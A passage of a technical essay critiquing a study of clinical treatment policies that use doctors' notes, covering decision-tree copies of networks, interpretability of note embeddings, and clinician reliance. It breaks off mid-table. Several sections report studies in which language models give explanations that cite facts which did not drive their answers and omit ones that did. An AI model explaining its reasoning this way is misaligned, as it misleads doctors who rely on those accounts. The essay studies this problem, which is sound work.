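Bertsimas and colleagues acknowledge that this shift is considerable. They suggest that a hospital could limit the share of changed treatments and reject networks that exceed the limit, or add a term to the training objective that penalizes each changed treatment. Neither would be hard, and it would be useful to know how much of the 32% would remain under a limit of, say, 20%.

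The liver networks change fewer treatments, 36% without notes and 38% with them. The multimodal liver trees have the highest estimated improvements of all the medical models in the study, 35% and 45%, even though nearly half of them give everyone the same treatment. The thirteen trees that do branch may account for much of the average improvement, but they also recommended the common treatment to at least 79% of patients on average.

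A large part of the estimated gain therefore probably comes from a blanket rule, with little tailoring to the patient. Scoring two trivial policies, surgery for everyone and surgery for no one, with the same reward matrices would test this directly. If either came close to 45%, little of the gain could be attributed to the networks or the notes. Such a large gain from a blanket rule would also be a reason to doubt the outcome estimates, since the patients who had surgery may have been more badly injured to begin with.

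The raw pacemaker rates allow a crude version of this check for valves. Among the patients of Paschalidis and colleagues, 13.6% of those with a Sapien valve needed a pacemaker, compared with 14.1% overall. If every patient had the Sapien rate, the overall rate would improve by 3%. The tabular networks' improvement of 3.4%, with outcomes estimated from the fields, is only slightly larger, although the two figures come from different sets of patients and the 3% ignores differences between the groups.

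### A tabular tree for the same decision

Paschalidis and colleagues also learned a tree for the valve choice directly from a reward matrix, without a network or note components. Its estimated improvement on the test patients was 16.9%, while the mirrored trees averaged 4.8% for the tabular networks and 10.1% for the multimodal ones. All three figures use outcomes estimated from tabular data.

This does not show that notes are unnecessary. The team trained trees on 20 splits and used the test results to pick the best 30, so the reported figure is for a tree chosen for its test result, whereas the figures for the mirrored trees are averages with no such selection. By a second method, described below, the chosen tree scored 21.5%, and the other twelve finalists and candidates scored between 3.5% and 17.0% on their own test patients. Picking the best of many trees can raise the result by as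 much as adding notes appears to.

The second method uses no outcome models. Within each of the tree's six groups, the researchers assume that patients who didn't get the recommended valve would have had the same pacemaker rate with it as those who did. This is easy to follow, but it works only if the doctors' choice of valve within a group was unrelated to the patient's risk. Some groups are also small.

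In one of them, 29% of the Sapien patients and 13% of the Evolut patients in the training half needed a pacemaker, so the tree recommends Evolut. In the test half, the rate was lower for Sapien (21%) than for Evolut (26%). The Evolut rates are based on only 23 patients in the training half and 31 in the test half.

The uncertainty is large. Resampling the test patients gave a 95% interval of about 4% to 38% for the group method and 4% to 28% for the estimates from outcome models. Scores also depend on which patients are in the test half. One of the other two finalists scored 17% on its own test half and 27% on the chosen tree's, which included some patients from the finalist's training data.

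Paschalidis and colleagues also tried the tree on 151 patients from a hospital in Greece and report a 16.6% reduction. Ten of these patients had needed a pacemaker, so this amounts to fewer than two pacemakers. None of this replicates the comparison with notes, and no other group appears to have repeated it.

### The revised results

The estimated improvements also changed between versions of the study. The preprint reported 32% for valves and over 40% for liver injuries. In the abstract of the journal version, Bertsimas and colleagues report over 40% for valves and 25% for liver injuries, so valves now show the larger gain.

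The new abstract gives one figure per dataset without specifying which reward matrix it comes from. In the preprint, changing the reward matrix alone moved the figure for the multimodal valve networks from 8.7% to 32.2%, so the old and new figures are hard to compare.

The fidelity figures and the count of constant trees come from the preprint. Since the estimated outcomes changed this much, the networks' recommendations may also have changed, and the drops of 3.3 and 3.6 points may not hold for the revised models.

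## Why notes can lower a tree's agreement with the policy

Bertsimas and colleagues were not surprised by the lower agreement. They say a tree can copy a tabular network more easily because the network takes fewer features as input. They add that multimodal data are more complex, which makes the resulting networks harder to explain with trees. Complexity is a vague explanation, but it could be right. The number of features alone cannot account for the drop.

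### More columns do not by themselves make copying harder

Suppose the best eight-leaf tree that uses only tabular fields matches a network on 800 of 1,000 training patients. If we add 32 note components to each patient's row and keep the network's recommendations the same, that tree still matches 800 patients, because a tree doesn't have to split on the new columns. The best eight-leaf tree on the wider table therefore matches at least 800.

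Extra columns can lower a tree's agreement with the policy on new patients, because the tree may split on a note component that matched the recommendations only by chance. But the figures that fell measured agreement on the training data, so something other than the number of columns must have changed.

The most obvious explanation is that a network trained with notes makes different recommendations, which a small tree may reproduce less well. The tree-fitting software may also have missed good trees, since more columns give its search more ways to get stuck on a worse one.

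The size of the trees may also have changed, because the software adds a penalty for every split. For example, if the penalty is 0.01 and a tabular tree with five splits disagrees with the network on 10% of patients, the total is 0.15. If a note component allows a tree with two splits that disagrees on 12%, the total is 0.14 and the software selects the smaller tree. Agreement falls from 90% to 88%, but the tree has three leaves instead of six. A drop in agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the number of leaves.

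There is also some theory on how much the number of columns matters. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) study rules that multiply each column by a weight, add up the results and choose between two options based on whether the total is positive. They scale each column to run from −1 to 1, and they scale the weights so that their absolute values add up to 1. The margin γ is the smallest distance between any patient's total and zero.

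Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that some single split agrees with such a rule on at least about 1/2 + γ/2 of the patients, which is 60% when the margin γ is 0.2, regardless of the number of columns. The tree size that guarantees a given accuracy also depends on the margin and not on the number of columns. However, if the columns have no fixed range, then for any tree size they can construct a dataset with only two columns that a weighted sum separates perfectly but on which no tree of that size does much better than chance.

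The guarantee is weak in practice because real margins are often tiny. In their datasets on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer, the margin was below 0.001 even after they removed the patients who did not fit a weighted sum. A margin of 0.001 guarantees only 50.05% agreement. Yet ordinary decision trees correctly classified 74% to 94% of test patients in these datasets. So the theory shows that the number of columns is not the obstacle, but it does not predict how well a tree will do on a particular hospital's data.

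### What a tree without the notes cannot reproduce

A hospital might want its tree to use only tabular fields, because nobody can interpret a note component. Such a tree must give the same recommendation to all patients with the same values in those fields. A multimodal network can recommend surgery for one of these patients and not for another because their notes differ.

The best the tree can do is pick the network's more common recommendation for each set of field values. Its fidelity can therefore be at most

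F(max) = E[ max over t of P(τ = t | table) ]

where τ is the network's recommendation, P(τ = t | table) is the share of patients with given field values for whom the network recommends treatment t, and E is the average over all patients.

Suppose 100 patients fall into two groups, and the patients within each group have identical fields. The network recommends surgery for 45 of the 60 patients in one group and 22 of the 40 in the other, and no surgery for the rest. A tree that recommends surgery for everyone matches the network on 45 + 22 = 67 patients. This 67% agreement is the ceiling, and neither more splits nor more training data can raise it. For a tabular network the ceiling is 100%, since its recommendation depends only on the fields.

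In real data, few patients have exactly the same fields, so a large enough tree could match the network on every training patient by memorising them. The ceiling on agreement matters for new patients. One way to estimate it is to train a flexible model, such as boosted trees, to predict the network's recommendations from the fields alone. Apart from sampling error, the ceiling is at least as high as that model's agreement on held-out patients.

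The trees of Bertsimas and colleagues could split on note components, so this particular ceiling did not apply to them. But the formula for the ceiling works for any set of columns, and a small tree uses only a few. The multimodal valve tree they discuss uses four: one note component, the patient's age, and two measures of how the valve's size compares with the patient's anatomy. If the other 31 note components affect the network's recommendations, this tree can reproduce their effect only to the extent that its four columns carry the same information.

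### Slanted boundaries

Even a tree that can use every note component may need many splits. For example, a network might use only two components and recommend the Evolut valve when their sum is above zero. On a plot of those two components, the network's boundary is a diagonal line. Each split in a tree compares one component with a threshold, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with vertical and horizontal lines.

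The best single split is a vertical line through the centre, at 45 degrees to the diagonal. The tree and the network disagree about the patients in the two wedges between the lines. If the components are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, the patients are spread evenly in all directions around the centre, so the wedges contain 2 × 45/360 = 25% of them, and the tree agrees with the network on the other 75%.

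With d components of equal weight, the angle grows and the agreement of the best single split is

1 − arccos(1/√d) / π

A deeper tree agrees with the policy more often, but a tree of depth 7, the maximum in the preprint's example trees, checks at most seven components for any one patient. Even if each check gave the component's exact value, rather than only which side of a threshold it falls on, agreement could not exceed 1 − arccos(√(7/d)) / π.

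| Components with equal weight | Best single split | Upper limit at depth 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | none |
| 4 | 66.7% | none |
| 8 | 61.5% | 88.5% |
| 16 | 58.0% | 73.0% |
| 32 | 55.7% | 65.5% |

With two components, a few more leaves remove most of the disagreement. The tree approximates the diagonal with a staircase, and with L leaves it can reach 1 − 1/(2L) agreement, which is 87.5% for four leaves and 95% for ten. With 32 components, a tree needs a depth of at least 16 to reach 75%. A full tree of that depth has 65,536 leaves, about 60 times the number of valve patients in the training half.

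Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) prove a more general result of this kind in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*. They study outcomes that are a sum of s smooth terms, each depending on one column, plus random noise. A tree's squared error falls no faster than n^(−2/(s + 2)) as the number of patients, n, grows. At that rate, halving the error takes 4 times as many patients when s is 2 and 131,072 times as many when s is 32, while methods designed for sums need far less data.

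A better search would not help, because the result holds even when someone chooses the tree's splits with full knowledge of the true rule. Tan and colleagues explain that the problem arises because each leaf's prediction is an average over only its own patients, so a component's effect must be estimated separately in each leaf, even when it is the same everywhere.

Their rate does not carry over directly to mirrored trees, because a network's recommendations are categories and contain no random noise. More relevant to this problem, they also treat a tree as a compressed description of the patients, which needs a minimum number of leaves for a given precision. For 32 independent normal components of equal weight, the standard formula from information theory implies that a tree with 128 leaves can reproduce at most 26% of the variance of the network's underlying score.

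Real networks are unlikely to be this hard for a tree to match. The first few note components vary the most, and a network may depend heavily on three or four of them. The multimodal valve trees matched their networks on 76% of the training patients, compared with 65.5% in the table. The comparison is loose, because training agreement includes some memorising and the table assumes that the network recommends each valve equally often. Still, the valve networks probably do not spread their weight evenly over 32 components.

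Tabular networks can have slanted boundaries too, and Santana and colleagues' trees had trouble even with a weighted sum of ordinary clinical fields. Slanted boundaries could explain the drop only if adding notes made them more slanted.

One reason to expect this is that doctors often use thresholds on fields such as age and kidney function, which each have their own column, while a note component is a mixture with no such meaning of its own. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) tests how much this matters by randomly rotating the columns of tabular datasets, which replaces each column with a mixture of all of them. The tree-based models beat the neural networks on the original columns, but the neural networks did better after rotation.

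*Back To The Roots* (2023) repeats the rotation test on anomaly detection in physics and adds columns of pure noise. With three noise columns, boosted trees did no better than chance on the rotated data. Principal component analysis is not a random rotation, but there is no particular reason to expect it to put a fact that should change the treatment into a single component.

*CaresAI at CT-DEB26* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using text embeddings and categorical fields to detect dosing errors in clinical trials. Logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum, did about as well as boosted trees, and both beat single decision trees. This fits the idea that the useful information lies along slanted directions, but it is not strong evidence, because single trees often lose to boosted trees on ordinary tables too. Some tree algorithms can split on weighted sums, and *A System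 for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* reports that this often gives very small trees. However, a weighted sum of note components is no easier to interpret than a single component.

### Few patients and thousands of possible splits

A yes/no field offers only one split, but a note component has a different value for almost every patient. The 361 liver patients in the training half therefore allow up to 360 thresholds per component, or 11,520 for all 32. Many of these thresholds separate the patients in almost the same way, but adding or removing a few patients can still change which split scores best.

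Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how much data is needed to choose a split reliably. They copied a random forest that diagnoses severe depression from an 88-question survey, using the answers of 836 people. They created artificial respondents by slightly altering real people's answers, ran the forest on them, and kept adding more until a statistical test indicated that the same split would probably be chosen again on fresh data. The number of respondents needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between two splits, so halving the difference quadruples the number.

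Some splits needed as many as 500,000 artificial respondents, the most the researchers allowed. With that much data, 86 of 100 repetitions produced the same tree, which requires at most five questions and agrees with the forest about 90% of the time. Bertsimas and colleagues fitted their trees to the training patients alone, using the tabular fields and 32 dense columns.

In a simulation with five columns, Zhou and colleagues needed up to a million artificial data points per split to get the same tree in all 100 repetitions. The extra data made the trees more stable but did not noticeably improve their agreement with the forest they copied, which averaged about 95%. Many different trees can copy a model equally well, so instability need not lower agreement, though it is a problem for anyone who reads the tree as an explanation.

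Lu and Lee (2022) explain in *Distillation Decision Tree* that when m splits are equally good and the algorithm picks among them at random, each is chosen 1/m of the time, however large the sample. In the example with 32 equally weighted components, each component would be the first split in one tree out of 32, so a committee that refitted the tree would nearly always get a different first split.

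The choice of column is a bigger problem than the threshold. Lu and Lee give an approximate 95% interval of ±1.5/n around the threshold, or ±0.004 with 361 patients, for a single column with data spread evenly from 0 to 1 and one best split. But an early error affects every later split, because it changes which patients reach the lower branches. Lu and Lee repeat each split about 100 times on newly generated data and keep the most frequent result.

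Such data is harder to generate for notes than for values such as age, because a slightly altered set of note components may not correspond to any text a doctor could write. It is safer to run the network on the records of other real patients, such as recent ones or patients from outside the study. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) also includes a warning that surrogates built with random sampling may represent the same policy inconsistently.

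Unstable splits can also lower training agreement by leading to a higher penalty on extra splits. Researchers commonly choose this penalty by testing trees on held-out patients. If a split on a note component improves agreement in one subset of patients but not in another, this procedure favours a higher penalty and a smaller tree, or in the extreme case a constant tree, which has no branches. This could be why constant trees were more common among the multimodal liver trees than among the tabular ones.

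With few patients, adding notes might also lead a network to fit more of the noise in its reward matrix and produce erratic recommendations that no small tree can copy. The evidence for this is weak. If notes had made the networks much more erratic, networks trained on different splits should have disagreed more, but their disagreement rose only slightly in the valve data and fell slightly in the liver data.

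### When a note makes the rule simpler

Notes don't always make a policy harder to copy. Suppose surgery is best for patients who are still bleeding inside the abdomen, and the radiology report mentions the bleeding but no tabular field records it. A tabular network has to infer the bleeding from blood pressure, pulse, haemoglobin and the need for transfusions. If it weights all four equally, and they behave like the components above, the best single split agrees with the network on 67% of patients.

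A multimodal network could base its recommendation on the report alone. If "still bleeding" had its own column, a tree with one split would copy this network perfectly. Adding the note would raise agreement from 67% to 100% and give doctors a rule they could check against the scan.

This works only if the fact ends up in one column. If it affects a dozen note components, the same simple rule may become a slanted boundary. Giving each word its own column doesn't fully solve this. In *Modeling Text with Decision Forests using Categorical-Set Splits* (2020), trees that tested one word at a time grew larger and generalised poorly. Most texts lack any given word, so most cases go down the same branch at each split.

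High agreement can also be a bad sign, because the tree and the network may both have picked up treatment leakage, meaning text that reveals the treatment already chosen. For example, the decisive sentence may be "patient scheduled for surgery".

### An experiment that would separate the causes

When Bertsimas and colleagues added notes to the network, they also added note components to the columns available to the tree. Testing the network and the tree each with and without notes, in all four combinations, would separate the effects of the two changes.

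| | Tree uses fields only | Tree can also use note components |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular network | A: known | B: missing |
| Multimodal network | C: missing | D: known |

The published drop is the difference between A and D. Filling in B and C would require no new networks, only 25 more trees for each missing combination in each dataset.

Comparing A with B tests the explanation based on the number of features, because both use the same network but the tree in B has more columns. If training agreement is lower in B when the number of leaves is fixed, the software has failed to find the best tree. If agreement falls only when the software sets the tree's size, the penalty caused the drop.

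A and C use the same columns for the tree but different networks, so comparing them shows how much harder the new recommendations are to reproduce from the fields. Comparing C with D shows how much of the lost agreement the note components recover. For example, if agreement were 79% in A, 70% in C and 76% in D, the new recommendations would lower agreement by nine points and the note components would raise it by six.

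Fitting boosted trees in the same four combinations would help distinguish missing information from slanted boundaries, because boosted trees can approximate slanted boundaries much better than a single small tree. If they also reach only 70% in C on held-out patients, the fields probably lack the information that the network takes from the notes. If they reach 95% in D while the single tree stays at 76%, the information is in the columns and a small tree cannot express the rule.

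Another control would be to train networks on shuffled notes, replacing each patient's note components with those of another patient chosen at random. These networks would have as many inputs as the multimodal networks but no information from the patient's own notes. If trees agreed with them as poorly as with the real multimodal networks, the content of the notes could not be the cause of the low agreement.

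All comparisons should use the same data splits and report both training and held-out fidelity for trees with two, four, eight and more leaves. They should also report kappa with each fidelity figure, because notes may change how often the network recommends each treatment. If the more common recommendation drops from 85% to 75% of patients, a tree with no branches loses ten percentage points of agreement even though it explains no less than before.

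With only 722 liver patients, the answer might still be unclear. Simulated records would allow a larger test, and *SimSUM* (2024) is a benchmark that pairs simulated tabular data with notes. Its tests include models that append averaged text embeddings to the tabular columns, much like the models of Bertsimas and colleagues. In a simulation, researchers could put a decisive fact in the table, in the note or in both, and would know beforehand which of the four combinations should lower agreement.

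## What an explanation can say about the text

A doctor reading a mirrored tree for a multimodal policy soon reaches a split with no medical meaning. In the preprint, the valve tree splits on one note component and the liver tree on two. Bertsimas and colleagues call the note features "not interpretable" but argue that the tabular splits, such as age and valve size, still give some insight. In the abstract of the journal version, they claim to recover interpretability only for tabular datasets.

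How much of a tree a clinician can interpret depends on where the note split is. If a valve tree first checks whether component 14 is above 0.8 and then applies a different age limit on each side, a cardiologist can read both age limits but can't judge which should apply to a given patient. If the note split is directly above two leaves, it affects few patients, and the rest of the tree is as readable as one built only on tabular data.

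A component is hard to interpret because it adds up 768 coordinates, each of which responds to many facts at once. Suppose heavy calcification in a report raises component 14 by 2, a weak heart raises it by 1.5, and a short, template-style report lowers it by 1. A patient with a weak heart then scores 1.5 with a full report and 0.5 with a template. If the threshold is 0.8, the branch this patient takes depends on the form of the report. A patient with heavy calcification is above the threshold with either form, for a reason unrelated to a weak heart. Real components probably mix far more than three influences, and nobody knows what they all are.

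The component labels can change when a hospital refits the compression on new patients. Principal component analysis does not fix which end of a component is positive, so high values can become low ones. Two components with similar variance can also swap numbers.

### Giving a component a name

The quickest method is to sort the notes by component 14 and read the 20 highest and the 20 lowest. Reading these 40 notes, out of about 1,063 in the valve training half, takes an afternoon. In the example above, the highest notes would be full reports of weak, calcified hearts and the lowest would be templated notes about healthier ones. A reader would probably name the component "severity" and miss the effect of the template, which matters most near the threshold.

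It is better to read notes from just above and just below the threshold, and to test the proposed name on notes the reader hasn't seen. If a cardiologist looking for "severity" can guess the correct side for only 55% of those notes, the name is nearly useless.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, automated this kind of reading for two clinical language models, including Clinical Longformer. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the model's internal numbers for each token as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 8,192 directions, of which 64 could be active at a token. The hope is that each direction, unlike a note component, corresponds to a single idea. Another language model then named each direction based on the ten passages where that direction was most active.

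About half of the directions matched at least one diagnosis code. Mu and Chen ran the naming model three times, and all three runs agreed on whether a direction was related to mortality for 83% to 88% of the directions. This measures the model's consistency, but consistent names can still be wrong, and no clinician checked them.

The models predicted death within 30 days of discharge, using almost 50,000 intensive-care discharge notes. In ClinicalBERT, the model that takes shorter text, directions named "palliative care" and "COPD exacerbation" raised the predicted risk, while several about walking independently lowered it. Mu and Chen estimated each direction's effect on a prediction with a quick gradient-based approximation. They checked it on 30 notes by removing the directions and measuring the effects, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.976. The scores are therefore a good guide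 to what the model responds to, provided the directions are named correctly.

The same dictionary could split a note component into named parts, because the compression is linear. If the embedding is the average of the token vectors, and the dictionary comes from the same layer, then

c(k) = a(1) · s(k,1) + a(2) · s(k,2) + … + constant + remainder

where a(j) is the average activity of direction j in the note, s(k,j) is how far direction j points along component k, and the remainder is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Nobody appears to have tried this on a treatment policy. The remainder could be large. A simple classifier that used only the dictionary's activities reached an AUC of 0.815 with Clinical Longformer, compared with 0.867 for a version trained directly on the task, although part of that gap may come from the extra training.

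A probe works in the opposite direction, from a finding to the note components. Someone labels a few hundred reports for, say, heavy calcification, then fits a small model that predicts the label from the note components. The labelling takes effort, and a probe can only test for findings that someone thought to label.

Probes are also easy to over-interpret. If a probe for calcification has an AUC of 0.90 on all 32 components but 0.60 on component 14 alone, information about calcification reaches the network, but a split on component 14 is not a split on calcification. Even a high AUC for component 14 would not prove that the policy responds to calcification, since it might respond to something correlated with it, such as the length of the report. Predicting the component from all the labelled findings together is a useful further check. If ten findings account for 30% of its variance, any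 name based on them leaves out most of that variance.

### From a component back to the words

Attribution methods divide a model's output among its inputs. The last step of the pipeline is easy to divide, because coordinate i adds exactly w(k,i) · (e(i) − m(i)) to component k. But the 768 coordinates have no interpretable labels, so the attribution has to go back through the language model to the words. The language model's output is not a sum of contributions from each word.

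Integrated gradients does this by moving gradually from a blank input to the real note. If x(i) is the list of numbers that represents token i and b(i) is its blank version, the token's contribution is

(x(i) − b(i)) · (average gradient of the component along the way)

with the products added up over the list. The contributions of all tokens sum to the difference between the component for the real note and for the blank. This takes perhaps dozens of runs of the language model per note, and the answer depends on what counts as blank.

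The method requires an output that changes smoothly. A tree's recommendation does not change smoothly, so one has to explain the component's value instead. For the policy network, a sensible quantity to explain is the difference between the two outputs, z(Sapien) − z(Evolut), whose sign determines the recommendation.

Two other common methods, LIME and SHAP, need only the ability to run the model. LIME deletes random sets of words, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a word over every possible order of adding the words. A note of 1,435 words has 2^1435 possible subsets of words, so the software has to sample or approximate.

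In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) tested LIME on a language model that predicts whether a patient with kidney stones will have a long hospital stay. They used 467 real discharge summaries and, in 20 of them, deleted the ten words that LIME ranked highest, one at a time. The model's confidence usually fell sharply after the first one or two deletions and hardly changed after the third or fourth, so most of the ten words mattered little. Deleting random words had a weaker effect, so LIME did find some words that mattered.

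Many of the highest-ranked items were underscores, numbers, and words such as "and", "Your" and "no". Miok and colleagues treat "no" as uninformative, which is debatable in a medical text, since "no active bleeding" and "active bleeding" could lead to opposite treatments. But a list that shows "no" without the words it negates is useless to a doctor, and removing "no", as they did for a second chart, is arguably worse.

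They also wrote an artificial note and had LIME make 500 versions with words missing. The model gave 86 of them (17.2%) a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including some close to gibberish. Without the model's prediction for the intact note, it is hard to say how much its confidence should have dropped for those versions. The more basic problem is that LIME builds its explanation from the model's predictions on texts that no doctor would write.

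*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict, within a set tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input, and if the model's training covered that kind of alteration. Clinical Longformer was not trained on notes with half the words deleted at random, so LIME would probably fail the second condition even where it passes the first.

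### Shares for whole data types

A simpler explanation gives one number for the fields and one for the notes. With just two data types, the Shapley value of the notes is

½ · [v(notes) − v(nothing)] + ½ · [v(both) − v(fields)]

where v is the result with only those data available. In other words, it averages what the notes add on their own and what they add on top of the fields.

Soenksen, Ma, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated multimodal artificial intelligence framework for healthcare applications*, applied this at a large scale in a system called HAIM (Holistic AI in Medicine). They trained 14,324 models on combinations of four data types (fields, measurements over time, text and images) to predict ten chest conditions, length of stay, and death within 48 hours. The result v was the test AUC, taken as 0.5 with no data. Images contributed most to predicting the chest conditions,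 and measurements over time to predicting length of stay and mortality.

These shares help a hospital decide which data are worth collecting. They describe average accuracy over many patients, so they can't explain a recommendation for a single patient. They are also easy to misread when data types overlap. If the AUC is 0.70 with fields, 0.65 with notes and 0.75 with both, the notes get ½ · 0.15 + ½ · 0.05 = 0.10. That is 40% of the total gain of 0.25 over chance (0.50), although adding the notes to the fields raises the AUC by only 0.05. The valve notes are reports on heart ultrasounds and CT scans, so they may well repeat measurements already in the table. Bertsimas and colleagues trained no valve network on notes alone, so nobody can calculate this split for their policies.

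For an individual patient, v can be the network's preference for surgery, with average values replacing whatever is left out. One policy might recommend surgery only if the report mentions bleeding and the blood pressure is low. For a patient with both signs, v is 1 with both data types and 0 with either one alone, so fields and notes each get half the credit. Another policy might recommend surgery if either sign is present. For the same patient, v is then 1 with either data type or both, and the credit is again split equally. The two policies have identical explanations for this patient, even though they would treat many other patients differently.

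An extra number can tell the cases apart:

v(both) − v(fields) − v(notes) + v(nothing)

The score is 1 when the policy requires both signs and −1 when either is enough. *SHAPE* (2022) likewise proposes a separate score, based on a model's accuracy, for how data types work together.

A single score for the notes as a whole does not show which statement mattered. If "still bleeding" adds 0.5 to the preference for surgery and "stable for six hours" subtracts 0.4, the notes get 0.1 and look unimportant, even though they contain the two statements a surgeon would most want to discuss. *Feature importance to explain multimodal prediction models* (2024) describes a two-step method that passes Shapley values back from each data type to its individual features. The researchers applied the second step only to ordinary fields known before the operation, where every feature already has a name.

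An explanation can even give a share of the credit to data that don't exist. When a patient has no CT report yet, the software must still feed the network something, such as the average of other patients' notes. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) measured how much credit such stand-ins receive. The study used complete records from 307 people with mild cognitive impairment, hid up to four expensive kinds of data, such as brain scans and spinal fluid tests, and predicted who would develop Alzheimer's dementia. Across five ways of filling the gaps, the hidden data received 12% to 23% of the credit, and 28% to 45% when all four kinds were hidden. Using a column that marks data as missing gave the lowest figure. The study did not include clinical notes, but a missing note poses the same problem.

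### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn all this into a paragraph that a doctor can read in seconds, but that paragraph can be wrong about the policy even when it describes the patient correctly. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces a reader and faithful if it reflects what the policy responded to.

In *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues, 2025), the successor to HAIM, a language model summarises the relevant parts of the record before a separate model makes the prediction. The average AUC over five tasks rose from 79.9% to 90.3%. A language model then writes an explanation from the summaries, the prediction and medical reference knowledge, with citations to the patient's documents. It gets no information about how the predictor weighted its inputs, so anything it writes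 about that weighting is a guess, as in one example where it writes that "the model likely weighed the recent trend of pulmonary improvement".

Two of the researchers rated 50 explanations per task from 1 to 5. The average scores for correct citations were 4.26 and 4.00 for fluid around the lungs, and 3.74 and 3.68 for death within 48 hours. These scores show that the explanations mostly cite the record correctly, but Petridis and colleagues did not test whether the cited findings influenced the prediction. One quick test would be to give the writing model the opposite prediction. If it produced an equally convincing paragraph for "high risk", the original paragraph would explain little about the predictor.

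Giving real attributions to the language model that writes the explanation helps, but only partly. Kamalov gave them to four language models under four sets of instructions and collected 51,200 reports. In reports from the freely downloadable models, statements about which data pushed the prediction up or down, and how strongly, matched the attributions 86% to 88% of the time. With no special instructions, these models' reports mentioned missing data in only 48% of cases. Naming the gaps in the prompt raised this to 88%.

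Statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were much less accurate. Kamalov checked them by restoring the hidden data and found that only 27% to 41% were correct. Checking each statement against the predictor before release raised accuracy to 69% for the downloadable models and 99.9% for a commercial one. A hospital that wants written explanations of a treatment policy should probably add a similar check, since better instructions alone did not fix the problem.

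Language models that make the decision themselves don't reliably explain it either. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave 150 medical exam questions to six models, most of them small or old by current standards. Each model answered and listed clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. The researchers then deleted these concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer, with rates ranging from 19.2% for symptoms to 31.8% for anatomy.

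This test is harsh. If three findings each point clearly to the same diagnosis, deleting any one of them should leave the answer unchanged, even if the model used all three. This could explain why correct answers scored lower (21.2%) than incorrect ones (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues present as a paradox. A model that only slightly favors one answer over another will also switch more often by chance. In the paper's worked example, two of the three concepts counted as causal are DiGeorge syndrome, which appears nowhere in the case as printed, and low parathyroid function, which appears only among the answer options. The study needed a control that deletes facts the model did not cite.

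*Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each concept in a medical question affects a model's answer with how often the model's explanation mentions it. For one question, Claude's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. Explanations from both Claude and GPT-4o often left out the patient's mental status, which had a relatively large effect. The models are old, and exam questions are much tidier than hospital notes. Still, two different methods found explanations that cite facts with little influence on the answer.

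### Whether doctors decide better

No experiment appears to have tested whether explanations change doctors' decisions when they use a treatment policy that reads notes. The nearest evidence comes from studies of diagnosis and general medical questions. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) summarises research that found almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but does not necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

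In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time (95% interval 51% to 78%). The comparison does not separate the effect of the sources from that of the answer.

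A study of skin disease diagnosis varied the explanations shown to 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Clinicians performed best when they got the prediction with no explanation, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people trusted both correct and incorrect written explanations, and found vague ones more convincing. The study used images, so a written explanation could not point to a sentence that the reader could look up.

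An explanation may be easier to check when it cites text. "Creatinine: +0.12" gives a doctor almost nothing to verify except the creatinine value. If the explanation is "The CT report describes heavy calcification below the valve", the doctor can check that report and has a good reason to distrust the recommendation if the report describes no such thing. By this argument, notes could make a policy's recommendations easier to challenge, even if they make the policy harder to copy into a decision tree.

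Some evidence from outside medicine supports this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, where everything needed to check an argument is on the page. People who saw a written rationale got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. They also recovered from 47.5% of the AI's errors, the highest rate of any group but still less than half. However, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in accuracy from written explanations. People relied on the AI more when they saw them, and the increase was at least as large when the AI was wrong as when it was right.

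Doctors' preferences don't show whether an explanation is accurate. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians accepted advice about blood products more readily with a clinical explanation than with SHAP values or the result alone, but greater acceptance is good only if the advice is good. By contrast, heart-care staff interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP bar charts once someone had explained them. One clinician approved because the top-ranked blood marker "matches what I would have guessed". That is a judgement of plausibility, and the clinician would have approved of the same chart even if it misrepresented the model.

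Checking a citation has a similar limit. A doctor can confirm that the calcification is in the CT report and matters for the choice of valve, but this doesn't show that the policy responded to it. That may be acceptable if the doctor treats the cited sentence as evidence and decides independently. It is more dangerous for the explanation to omit a statement that drove the recommendation, like the mental status in *Walk the Talk?*, because the doctor would have to read the whole record to notice it.

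## How notes change the estimate of which treatment is better

An explanation of a policy can't include a fact that the policy never received. If radiologists write "still bleeding" in their reports but no tabular field records it, a policy that uses only tabular data can be easy to copy and explain and still recommend the worse treatment.

The problem is confounding, which occurs when a factor influences both the treatment chosen and the outcome. Bleeding is a confounder if surgeons operate more often on bleeding patients and those patients are also more likely to die.

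### An example in which the better treatment reverses

Suppose 200 liver patients have identical tabular fields, but half of them are still bleeding according to their reports.

| | Surgery | Died | No surgery | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
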